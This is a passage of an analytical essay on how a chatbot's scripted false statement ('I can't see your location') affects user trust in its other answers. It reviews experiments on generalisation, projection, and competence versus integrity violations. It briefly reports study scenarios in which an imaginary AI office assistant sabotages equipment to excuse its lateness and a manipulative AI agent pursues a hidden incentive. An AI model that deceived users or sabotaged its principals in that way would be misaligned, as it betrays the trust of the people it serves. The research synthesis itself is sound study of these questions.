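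The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are all much the same. In a study of unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms as more alike than people (5.60 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for the difference in expected failures. In another study, some participants read that the algorithms had been trained by different contractors and had very little in common. They rated a second algorithm 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among those who had not read this, and their rating was no longer clearly higher than the rating for a person. The difference also disappeared when a person made the final decision with the algorithm's help.

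Knowing more about AI did not prevent the effect. Participants who worked or had trained in technology showed it too, and scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference. People who were uncomfortable with new technology showed it more strongly. So even a user who understands how chatbots work might treat one system's failure as evidence about another.

These studies compare a failed algorithm with a failed person. They do not include a group that read about an algorithm that worked, so they can't show how much one failure lowers people's expectations of other AI systems. The second algorithm also did the same job as the first, so the first one's failure is better evidence about the second than a filter's error would be about a model's cooking advice. A miscalculated benefit is a failure of competence, and distrust might spread differently after an apparent lie.

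In a further study, Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with brands. After a scandal over miscalculated benefits, participants rated the chance of another algorithm failing at 5.14 and of another brand failing at 4.21. Users who attribute a scripted error to AI in general might therefore expect the same from a rival chatbot, while those who blame the company might expect better.

Ross found that participants were more likely to accept a robot's recommendation after an obvious error than a human teammate's after the same error. People may forgive a machine's mistake more readily than a person's and still treat it as a sign of what other machines will do.

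### How well the results apply to chatbots

A chatbot gives users few reasons to judge its components separately, because everything appears under one name and usually in one style. Participants in the gauge studies could see that there were several aids, and some knew exactly how reliable each one was, but a faulty aid still affected how they treated the others. Many chatbot users have no such information. Some may not know that there is a second component, so any trust they lost after an error would be trust in the assistant as a whole.

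The main reason to expect distrust to spread less from a filter to a model is that they do different jobs. In the experiments on gauge aids, drones and lighting, the components within each experiment all did the same job, so a fault in one was some evidence about the rest. A filter's mistake in classifying a question about location is little evidence of how accurate the model is about food safety. A user who understood this might lose little trust in the model.

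However, doing different jobs only partly protects components from losing users' trust when another one fails. Oxygen masks and video screens have little in common, yet trust in both was lower after the imagined failure. The difference also helps only when users can see it. In the Ludlow case, the location line and the advice about rice both look like answers from the same assistant. Users can see that the subjects differ, but whether they carry doubt from one to the other depends on what they infer from a wrong answer.

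A good record may also protect trust in the model. In the smart home, the other components kept working, and trust in them did not fall significantly in either group. But the students could tell at once whether the lights were right. A chatbot user can't tell at a glance whether advice about rice is correct, so even a long series of good answers may reassure them less.

It is therefore plausible that a scripted error somewhat lowers trust in the system's other answers, especially among new users and for answers on a closely related subject. There is much less evidence that one error makes people distrust everything. The experiments that measured behaviour used components that failed repeatedly, and the studies of a single failure only asked people to rate their trust in an imagined situation. Even after the living-room component had failed in 40% of its attempts, the students mostly avoided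 that component and kept using the others.

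## What people infer from one wrong answer

A user who doesn't know about the safety layer will treat "I can't see your location" as an ordinary wrong answer from the assistant. Whether they then doubt the advice about rice depends on how people generalise from one mistake by a single AI system. Researchers have tested this with exam questions, trivia, maths problems and parenting advice. In some experiments most people changed nothing, while in others trust in the AI's answers on a second subject fell by more than half as much as trust in its answers on the first. None of the experiments included a safety layer, but one used a chatbot that chooses its replies from a stock of pre-written answers, so its mistakes closely resemble scripted errors.

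### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this kind of inference with what they call the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a different question. The function gives the chance, from 0 to 1, that the person thinks the model will answer x correctly. Subtracting what they believed beforehand gives the change in belief:

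Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

For the Ludlow user, x′ is the question about how the assistant knew their town, and x is the question about rice. If the user gave the assistant a 90% chance of being right about rice before the location line and 80% afterwards, the change is −0.1. The third premise holds only if this change is clearly negative even when the two questions are unrelated.

To measure such changes, Vafa and his co-authors showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Respondents judged an unnamed, hypothetical model rather than a product they used.

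In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, people usually gave the same estimate before and after. This is direct evidence against the idea that one wrong answer discredits all the others.

The researchers then searched for pairs that would change people's beliefs, since they could learn little about how people generalise from pairs that changed nobody's mind. After each of seven rounds, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, then took most of the next round's questions from the top tenth of its predictions. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

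The researchers then used BERT to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance that someone would change their belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures may be too high for everyday use, because BERT had learned mainly from pairs chosen to produce changes. The gap between them is more informative and suggests that people generalise more readily from failures than from successes. The figures don't measure how much a belief changes.

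Some of the predictions are easy to understand. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect their beliefs about arithmetic. Difficulty also mattered, as a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer to it was more likely to change their expectations.

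### A game of sixty bets

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust over time through bets. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and the system's confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The researchers simulated the AI system, which let them control every error. They also invented the facts behind the questions, so participants couldn't look up the answers and had little except the confidence score to guide them.

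Normally the simulated system was right 70% of the time, and it showed lower confidence when it was wrong. After ten such questions, some participants met a run of confident errors, which were wrong answers with a confidence of 70% or more. The system then went back to normal for the rest of the game. Different groups saw different numbers of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bet (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) |
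|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The fall after a single confident error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If one error had no effect, a change at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with either a small loss of trust or none. The falls after three or more errors were significant, although seven or nine errors lowered bets no more than five did.

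The effect of five errors lasted. More than 25 questions after the last error, participants were still betting 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents in the group that saw none. They also earned less, about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.3. But the whole game took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that longer gaps between uses might weaken their trust or mistrust.

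Even the group that saw one confident error would typically also have seen about three low-confidence errors in the first ten questions. Participants could allow for those because the low confidence score indicated that the answer might be wrong. A fixed line such as "I can't see your location" comes with no such warning, so when it is wrong, it resembles a confident error more than a low-confidence one.

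Another experiment mixed trivia and maths questions, and the system made confident errors on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so about 56% of the loss spread to the type without confident errors. If the same share applied to the half-cent fall after a single error, bets on the other type would drop by less than 0.3 cents out of a possible 10.

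The confidence score may partly explain this spread. It appeared beside both types of question, so participants who saw it fail on maths had good reason to doubt it on trivia. The Ludlow user has other information to judge by, including what they already know about leftovers, so the game may overstate how far their doubt would spread.

### One assistant, several subjects

A more recent experiment is closer to how people use chatbots, because one assistant handled three unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They wrote the system's outputs in advance and fixed how often it was right on each task. Participants estimated its accuracy as they worked.

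People carried over part of their estimate from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the standard rule for learning from evidence prescribes.

About a third of a difference in belief about one task carried over to an unrelated task. Some of that link may come from people who are optimistic about AI and give high estimates for everything. Biswas and colleagues found that people who were more inclined to trust automation began with higher estimates. The part that comes from people applying what they learned on one task to another could therefore be smaller than a third.

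People seem to expect an AI system, more than a person, to be either good at everything or bad at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After every 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then learned the real scores.

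The researchers had matched the AI systems to people with similar strengths and weaknesses. Participants who received this feedback still treated the AI's abilities in the four subjects as much more closely linked than a person's. They came to see the AI as better at some subjects than others, but their estimates for each subject stayed too close to its overall average.

One group judged an AI system that did badly overall. After the first round of feedback, these participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects by similar amounts. They should have raised their estimates for maths and video games, where the AI was doing better than they had expected. Poor results in some subjects had apparently lowered their opinion of the AI in these two as well.

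High expectations may have made the disappointment greater. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right out of 12 than they did themselves, while they expected another person to get only 0.8 more. They saw only the scores, so the quality of the models' writing can't have influenced them. Kelly and colleagues ran the study in January 2023 with models that are now very old, UnifiedQA and one prompted with the Zero-shot-CoT method. People who have used chatbots for years may start with different expectations.

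### Why failing an easy task looks damning

When a person fails at something easy, others take it as a sign of low ability. Suppose a strong student correctly answers 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student correctly answers 90% and 20%. The weak student fails easy questions ten times as often as the strong one, but hard questions only twice as often. If someone thinks a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, one failure on a hard question should reduce the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 33%, while one failure on an easy question should reduce it to 9%.

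This reasoning works for AI only if AI finds the same things easy as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the assumption that it does human projection. They express it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a person judges the AI by what is actually hard for it. At 1, they assume that whatever is easy for people is also easy for the AI.

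To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, and its success was almost unrelated to how many people got each problem right. Participants nevertheless overestimated its performance on the problems people found easiest, expecting it to solve about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, expecting only 65%.

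The same participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and gave a new estimate. As the theory predicts, a failure on an easy problem reduced their estimates more than a failure on a hard one, but the effect was modest. On average, 9% of people got an easy problem wrong and 77% got a hard one wrong. According to the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size would make the estimate fall by about 5 percentage points more, compared with about 11 points more for judgements about another person.

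People also project onto newer models. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. On average, the predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and each person's predictions leaned towards their own choices. Participants with more experience of AI were no better at predicting its choices. The experiment was about preferences, so it supports the general idea of projection but doesn't show that mistakes on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust.

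A product's presentation can strengthen projection. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system, and saw whether each attempt succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI.

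For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For another 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the black-box group, 73% found the best plan, compared with 55% in the Morgan group. The black-box group's final beliefs about how well the AI did on easy problems were unrelated to their beliefs about how well it did on hard ones, which suggests that they judged the two separately.

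An earlier, larger sample of 309 people also showed that fewer participants chose the black box for everything. But it did not show that more of them found the best plan, perhaps because many misjudged which problems people found hard. The researchers were looking for overuse of the AI, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a human-like chatbot loses more trust after an error. It does suggest that human-like features encourage people to form a single opinion of the whole system, and most chatbots have a name and write as "I".

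### The parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested projection on Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and shows the answer stored with it. Staff have checked each answer, so the advice is sound, but sometimes it answers a question the user did not ask. These replies count as scripted errors, although they come from the product's main answering system and not from a safety layer.

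The researchers looked through real conversations for pairs of mistakes that were equally useless, but where one was stranger than the other. One user had asked which car seat brand to buy. A reply about where to install a car seat doesn't help, but a person might misread the question that way. It is much harder to imagine a person replying with the best brand of baby food. Parents rated how useful each reply was and how likely a reasonable human was to make the same mistake.

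In the main experiment, 905 people who were expecting or raising children read five of Dewey's conversations. The first three replies were useful. In the last two, 451 participants saw relatively reasonable mistakes and the other 454 saw unreasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated how much they trusted it.

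Estimates and trust fell in both groups, but after the unreasonable mistakes the drop was 80% larger for estimates and 75% larger for trust. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. The two sets of mistakes were equally useless, so the difference probably came from what people inferred from them about Dewey's other answers.

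The researchers also checked who used Dewey in the next three weeks. The shares were 3.3% and 1.3%, only about 15 and 6 people, so this result is much less certain than the result for the choice of link. *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), the plan registered before the experiment, named the choice of link as the main measure of engagement and listed later use as something the researchers might study.

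Every participant saw two mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much a single mistake reduces trust, or how many people would have chosen the chatbot if they had seen none. Participants were also reading other people's conversations, and a bad answer to someone else may matter less to them than a bad answer to their own question. Still, the experiment shows that equally useless mistakes by the same kind of system can reduce trust by different amounts, depending on how strange they look. Even after two strange mistakes in a row, nearly four in ten people preferred the chatbot to the articles.

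### A newer test with a different result

If easy failures are especially damning, people should also pay less to use an AI system that makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

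Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A higher bid meant they thought success was more likely. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Every group saw at least one error, so these figures can't show the effect of the first one. But people who had just seen the tool fail half the time would still pay to use it.

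Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (averages of 23 and 25 cents, p = 0.161). However, participants who saw easy failures lowered their stated expectations of how useful AI in general would be to them by more than those who saw hard failures. Easy failures may therefore damage people's opinion of AI without much effect on what they will pay to use a particular tool.

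Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept strange failures if they can see the pattern. The experiment made the pattern easy to see, because the diagrams ran roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse, and participants saw a summary of the results. Someone who notices that a tool fails only on short diagrams knows when to avoid it. Dewey's readers had no such pattern to learn, because they couldn't have predicted from a question about car seats that the answer would mention baby food.

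The Ludlow user is in a similar position to Dewey's readers. Because the user doesn't know which words trigger the location line, they can't predict the next false statement. If Anthis and colleagues are right, this unpredictability could make the line more damaging than its subject alone would suggest, though no one has tested that with a scripted message.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Vafa and colleagues recorded whether each person changed their mind, while Dhuliawala and colleagues averaged bets over a whole group. If three people in ten cut their bets by 2 cents and the other seven change nothing, the average falls by 0.6 cents. Average trust on an unrelated subject can therefore fall even when most people keep their opinions.

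The studies also differed in how many errors people saw. People in the exam-question survey saw a single answer, while participants in the trivia study saw scores for up to 16 sets of questions. In the betting game, the clearest falls followed at least three confident errors. Repeated errors are better evidence than a single error that something is wrong with the whole system. In the one experiment that varied the number of confident errors from zero upwards, a single error produced no significant fall.

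Participants also had different amounts of other information. Someone who sees an invented question with a confidence score has little to judge by except the system's record. Someone who reads an exam question about history can also use their own ideas about what language models know, and a mistake in chemistry may seem irrelevant. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest a similar explanation for the pilot survey, that people see ability in maths and physics as closely related, but not ability in maths and literature.

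A newer, more capable model would not have changed what participants saw in several of the experiments, because these used simulated systems or showed people only whether an answer was right. But people's expectations may have changed. The newest models make fewer simple mistakes, so users could find a remaining one more surprising, or they could remember so many good answers that one bad one hardly counts. The two experiments from 2026 don't settle this, because both controlled the tool's errors and neither repeated the earlier studies exactly.

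### What this suggests about the location line

A scripted error is often about something that people find trivially easy. A person who had just suggested a walk from Ludlow would remember being told about Ludlow, so it would seem absurd if they then said they had no idea where the user lived. A user who projects human abilities onto the assistant will find the same statement from it just as absurd, like the student's failure on an easy question in the earlier example.

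That comparison is misleading if a rule inserted the line, because the model didn't generate an answer to the question. But users who don't know about the rule will judge the assistant as if the model had failed to answer correctly.

The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much the location line might reduce a user's trust in the advice about rice. Suppose the line makes the user 20 percentage points less confident in what the assistant says about personal data. If between a third and 56% of that loss spread to the rice advice, as in the experiments that covered several topics, confidence in that advice would fall by about 7 to 11 points. Someone who had been 90% sure of it would still be about 80% sure. The actual drop could easily be smaller, because those experiments involved more than one error and cooking has little to do with privacy. It could be larger if the line seemed especially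 strange.

All of these studies treat a wrong answer as a sign of what the AI system can do. But the Ludlow user may decide that the assistant knew where they lived and chose to deny it, because incompetence hardly explains a mistake that is so easy to avoid.

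## Why an apparent lie may spread further than a mistake

A user who thinks the assistant lied about knowing their location has a different reason to doubt it than a user who thinks it got confused. Scripted errors invite suspicion of lying because a person wrote the script and may have known it was false. The evidence on whether this suspicion makes distrust spread further is indirect. It comes from research on how people judge one another, court rules about lying witnesses, and studies of voice assistants, robots and imaginary office chatbots.

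### What people conclude from a failure or a lie

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Competence-based trust is the belief that someone has the skills a job requires, and integrity-based trust is the belief that they follow acceptable principles. A competence violation suggests that the speaker is unable to get things right, while an integrity violation suggests that the speaker is willing to mislead.

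According to a theory that Reeder and Brewer published in 1979, people draw different conclusions from a mistake than from a lie. They assume that a skilled person may do well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person can only do badly. One failure therefore proves little, because a skilled person could have had a bad day. But people expect an honest person never to lie, whatever the temptation, and a dishonest person to tell the truth when it suits them. One lie therefore seems to reveal the speaker's character, and later truthful statements do little to repair the damage, since a liar could have made them too.

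Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose a user is 90% sure an assistant is skilled, and thinks a skilled assistant gets 10% of questions wrong and an unskilled one 40%. After one wrong answer, they should still be 69% sure it is skilled. Suppose they are also 90% sure it is honest, and think an honest assistant lies once in 1,000 answers and a dishonest one once in 20. After one lie, they should be only 15% sure it is honest.

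Distrust caused by an apparent lie could also reach other subjects, because people need a speaker both to know the truth and to be willing to tell it. Knowledge varies by subject, so an assistant that is confused about its own data may still know about food storage. But honesty matters for every subject, so if the Ludlow user stops believing that the assistant is honest, they have a reason to doubt its advice about rice, however much it knows about cooking.

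The weak point in this argument is that people usually lie for a reason. Someone who lies about their age may be reliable about train times, and no one has an obvious reason to mislead the user about leftovers.

### The tax accountant

In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, 71 students watched a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter mentioned an accusation from the applicant's former employer that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had understated the income intentionally.

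Each accusation lowered the students' ratings of both her competence and her integrity. The suspected deceit made her seem less skilled, which fits the argument, but the suspected ignorance also made her seem less honest. Kim and colleagues think this may be because the video stopped right after the accusation, leaving the students to wonder what else would come out. They compared ratings before and after each accusation, which doesn't show whether the alleged deceit did more damage than the alleged ignorance.

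In the main experiment, 200 students also saw the applicant respond. She either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. In general, an apology worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and a denial when she was accused of deceit. This pattern appeared in ratings of her integrity, in willingness to hire her and in the responsibilities participants would give her, but not in ratings of her competence. It fits Reeder and Brewer's theory, because admitting a mistake reveals little about a person's ability, while admitting deceit confirms suspicions about their character.

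In a second experiment, participants also saw evidence of whether she was guilty. When it showed that she was, they trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied it. Kim and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that proof of guilt shows an earlier denial to be a lie. The Ludlow user has such proof from the start, in the walking route. A denial therefore gives them another reason to distrust the assistant, though it might have reassured them if they had only a vague suspicion.

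Declining to comment may not help much either. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that it was a poor response to both kinds of violation. It doesn't dispel suspicion of guilt or give any sign that the person will do better.

The experiments involved a person the participants had just met. Kim and colleagues chose this situation because early impressions shape a relationship. Their results therefore apply more readily to someone trying a chatbot for the first time than to someone who has used it for years.

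### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts have long had to decide how much one lie should count against a witness. The Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". Harris, an appeals court judge in the District of Columbia, traced it to a rule that disqualified convicted felons as witnesses. Perjury was a felony, so jurors who found that a witness had lied under oath had to disregard everything the witness said. American courts turned this into an instruction that jurors must reject all the testimony of a witness who had lied about something that mattered to the case. By the time Harris wrote, only Georgia still applied that strict rule, while several other places told jurors that they *may* reject all the testimony.

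Harris was deciding an appeal by a man convicted of trying to steal bed sheets from a department store. One store detective testified that he had not discussed the case with his colleague before the trial, but the colleague testified that they had. The defence asked for the jury to be instructed on the maxim, and the trial judge refused. Harris upheld the refusal and ended the use of the instruction in the District's courts. Jurors already knew that they could believe all, part or none of a witness's testimony, and the instruction might suggest that the judge thought someone had lied.

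Other courts have kept the idea but limited it. The Mississippi Supreme Court (1922) held that a witness must have known the statement was false, because this knowledge justifies doubting the rest. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), requires the lie to be deliberate and "about something important". Even then, jurors may accept the parts of the testimony they think are true. In *Li v. Holder*, the same circuit allowed immigration officials to reject one of a woman's claims because of material inconsistencies in her testimony about another.

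An observer can also see a lie where there is none. In *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, Posner (2007) reviewed the case of an asylum seeker from Cameroon. The immigration judge suspected that the man had forged a supporting document, because both it and his own statement said "die heart" instead of "diehard". Posner noted that "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroon. He sent the case back for a new hearing because the immigration judge had failed to separate material lies from innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations.

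The immigration judge suspected forgery because he didn't know what had caused the odd wording. A user who doesn't know that a rule inserted the location line could make the same error. This is more likely because the line is about location. American courts once applied the maxim to facts a person could hardly get wrong, such as their country of birth or where they lived.

These rules are about how jurors *should* reason, so they don't show how people react to a lie. Posner quotes the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called the maxim "primitive psychology". Wigmore meant this as a criticism, but the maxim could still describe how many people think, even if it is a bad guide to the truth.

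### Four versions of the location line

Four different histories could lie behind the words "I can't see your location", and only some of them involve deceit.

In the first version, the line is out of date because nobody changed it when the model gained access to the user's town. This is a competence violation by the company, which failed to check its own messages. It gives users reason to doubt the product's other fixed messages, which may be just as old, but little reason to doubt advice that the model has just composed.

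In the second version, a developer notices that the line has become false but leaves it in place, perhaps because an accurate message would have to change with each user's privacy settings. The motive is only convenience, but a user who found out could reasonably call it an integrity violation, because the developer knowingly let users read a false statement. The user might then wonder what other false statements the company has left uncorrected for convenience.

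The third version is a deliberate lie that protects the user. Suppose the developer worries that a violent partner might pick up the user's phone and ask the assistant where the user has been. A flat denial to everyone would keep that information from the partner, but it would also mislead the user, who may never learn why.

In the fourth version, the company writes the denial to avoid awkward questions about how much data it collects.

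*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical account of honesty, defines an act as honest if it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Objective reasons are those that "a fully informed and beneficent bystander" would consider when advising that person. On this account, honesty comes in degrees, so one false statement can be more dishonest than another.

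In both the third and fourth versions, a bystander who knew the full story would have a warning for the user that had little to do with rice. In the third, the bystander could say that the developer had been looking after the user, but that the user shouldn't take the assistant's statements about data at face value. In the fourth, the bystander would have to say that the company puts its own interests before the user's. The user would then have reason to doubt the assistant wherever those interests conflict, such as when it explains what the company stores or recommends a paid subscription.

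The user has no such bystander and sees the same sentence in all four versions. If they guess it is a lie, an outdated line could do as much damage as a self-serving one. This is consistent with the account in *Honesty and Its Limits*, in which an honest act may fail to win trust and a dishonest one may succeed.

### Wrong answers from voice assistants

Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, had people rate a voice assistant's ability and integrity separately after different kinds of failure. They first collected 199 real failures from 107 users and sorted them into 12 types. They then asked 268 other users to imagine that an assistant they had used before had made these mistakes. Each person read one example of each type and rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the assistant can generally respond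 accurately (ability), that its makers designed it to satisfy users' commands (benevolence), and that it will not cause harm to its users (integrity).

One type of failure was giving wrong information. In one example, an assistant said that a restaurant was open until 1am, and the user drove there to find that it had closed at 11.30pm. Failures of this type produced the lowest average integrity rating of all 12 types, 53.6, but only the sixth-lowest average ability rating, 44.0. Failures to respond to the assistant's name produced a lower ability rating, 41.2, but a higher integrity rating, 61.8.

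The contrast fits the idea that a false statement makes a machine seem less principled than a simple malfunction does. But none of the assistants was caught in an apparent lie, and the statement used to measure integrity was about harm, not honesty. Participants may have given lower ratings only because a wasted drive is a harm. Because they rated no assistant that had worked properly, the ratings show differences between failures, not how much each failure reduced trust.

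Baughan and colleagues also asked how far people would trust the assistant to play a song, text a colleague or transfer money. Confidence in its ability predicted the answers best for all three tasks, though confidence in its integrity predicted them too. If the same is true of chatbots, a user who doubts the assistant's honesty may still use it for tasks they think it does well.

### One dishonest chatbot and all the others

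Moral spillover occurs when one member's actions change how people morally judge the whole group or its other members. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested it in two experiments with imaginary office assistants. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary software and does its work.

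The first experiment had 720 participants, who read about either an AI chatbot or a human personal assistant. They then judged how likely assistants of the same kind were to behave immorally, for instance by doing something illegal after an authority figure had told them not to. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had the name Ezal, and participants judged AIs and humans in general. These are the average ratings of the groups that the assistant belonged to, on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means that people expect more immoral behaviour:

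| Group | After the neutral act | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, one bad chatbot made participants think worse of chatbots, and the effect was not significantly different for human assistants. In the second, one bad AI made participants think worse of all AIs, but one bad person did not make them think worse of people in general. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as much alike and other people as varied, though they did not test this. Longoni and colleagues explained the spread of distrust between government algorithms the same way.

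People's expectation that AIs in general would act morally, for instance by saving someone in danger, changed less, falling from 4.95 to 4.73. One immoral act apparently made AIs seem more capable of wrongdoing but not much less capable of good.

The experiments measured moral judgements, not belief in factual answers. Someone could think chatbots are more likely to break the law and still believe what one says about how long rice keeps. The comparison group read about an assistant that had done nothing wrong, not one that had made an honest mistake. The results therefore show that the effect of apparent wrongdoing spreads, but not that it spreads further than the effect of a mistake. Sabotaging colleagues is also far more serious than making a false statement about location.

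### Recent experiments with deception

Two newer experiments used machines that misled people directly. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that handed something over normally with one that first teased people by deceiving them, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. Participants enjoyed the trick and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but also as less ethical, transparent and benevolent. This is good evidence that people can judge a machine's skill separately from its morals, and that deception can raise their opinion of its skill while lowering their opinion of its morals.

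The robot's perceived reliability fell the most. Participants may have been describing what happened, since a robot that tricks people during a handover is less reliable at handing things over, so the fall may not show that distrust spread from the robot's honesty to its performance. People who expect a joke may also forgive being tricked more easily than people who ask a serious question about their privacy.

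*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is closer to the chatbot case. Participants received advice from a manipulative AI agent with a hidden incentive. Some used an interface that exposed its tactics, while others learned the truth only at the end. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had seen the tactics exposed. They also still rated the agent's advice lower than the other group did after everyone had learned about the incentive.

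People who discover that one AI system has manipulated them may therefore trust other systems less, even without help in spotting the tactics. But both groups dealt with a manipulative agent, so the results can't show whether an honest but mistaken agent would have damaged trust less. The agent's deception was also sustained and aimed at changing people's choices, while the location line is a single sentence.

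Admitting an error may have the opposite effect to denying one. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), which applies Kim and colleagues' distinction to social chatbots, cites earlier research in which AI agents that took responsibility for errors gained trust because they seemed honest. It also suggests that errors matter more when a chatbot has built a social connection with the user through small talk and personal conversation. If so, the same false denial might damage trust more in a companion app than in a search assistant.

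### Whether people think software can lie

All of this matters less if users agree with Mhairi Aitken that software has no intentions and so can't lie, as many people seem to. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 28 people considered a scenario that the researchers had written to illustrate dishonesty, in which an overexcited language model helps someone plan a holiday and makes increasingly fantastical suggestions. Fifteen people called this bad behaviour, nine were undecided or had mixed views, and four thought it was good, having missed the untruths. The most common description among those who objected was that it was a hallucination, an untruth that nobody intended.

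If most users reacted to the location line in this way, they would treat it as a competence violation, and the argument about character would not apply. But invented holiday attractions are a familiar kind of AI error, and readers have little reason to suspect a motive. When an assistant denies knowing something it has just shown it knows, the denial looks more like concealment. The Snapchat user who complained of gaslighting evidently saw it that way.

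Users can also believe that software cannot lie and still conclude that someone has lied to them. Manoli and colleagues describe a study in which Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people about decisions that put others at risk. When the decision caused harm, people blamed an AI system less than they blamed a person or a corporation. Stuart and Kneer argue that people look for a human to hold responsible when a machine does harm. Manoli and colleagues also cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them.

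This kind of blame can be accurate, because a person may have decided that the machine should mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, the researchers wrote instructions that allowed an AI adviser to lie to participants. Someone who writes a location line they know is false is in a similar position, except that the users have not agreed to be in an experiment.

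When users blame the company, their distrust may be less likely to spread to rival products, as Longoni and colleagues suggested in their comparison with brands. Within the company's own product, however, distrust can spread beyond the safety layer to the main model, because the same company trained or chose that model. A user who thinks the company lied about location to protect itself may suspect that it has shaped the model's answers for the same purpose.

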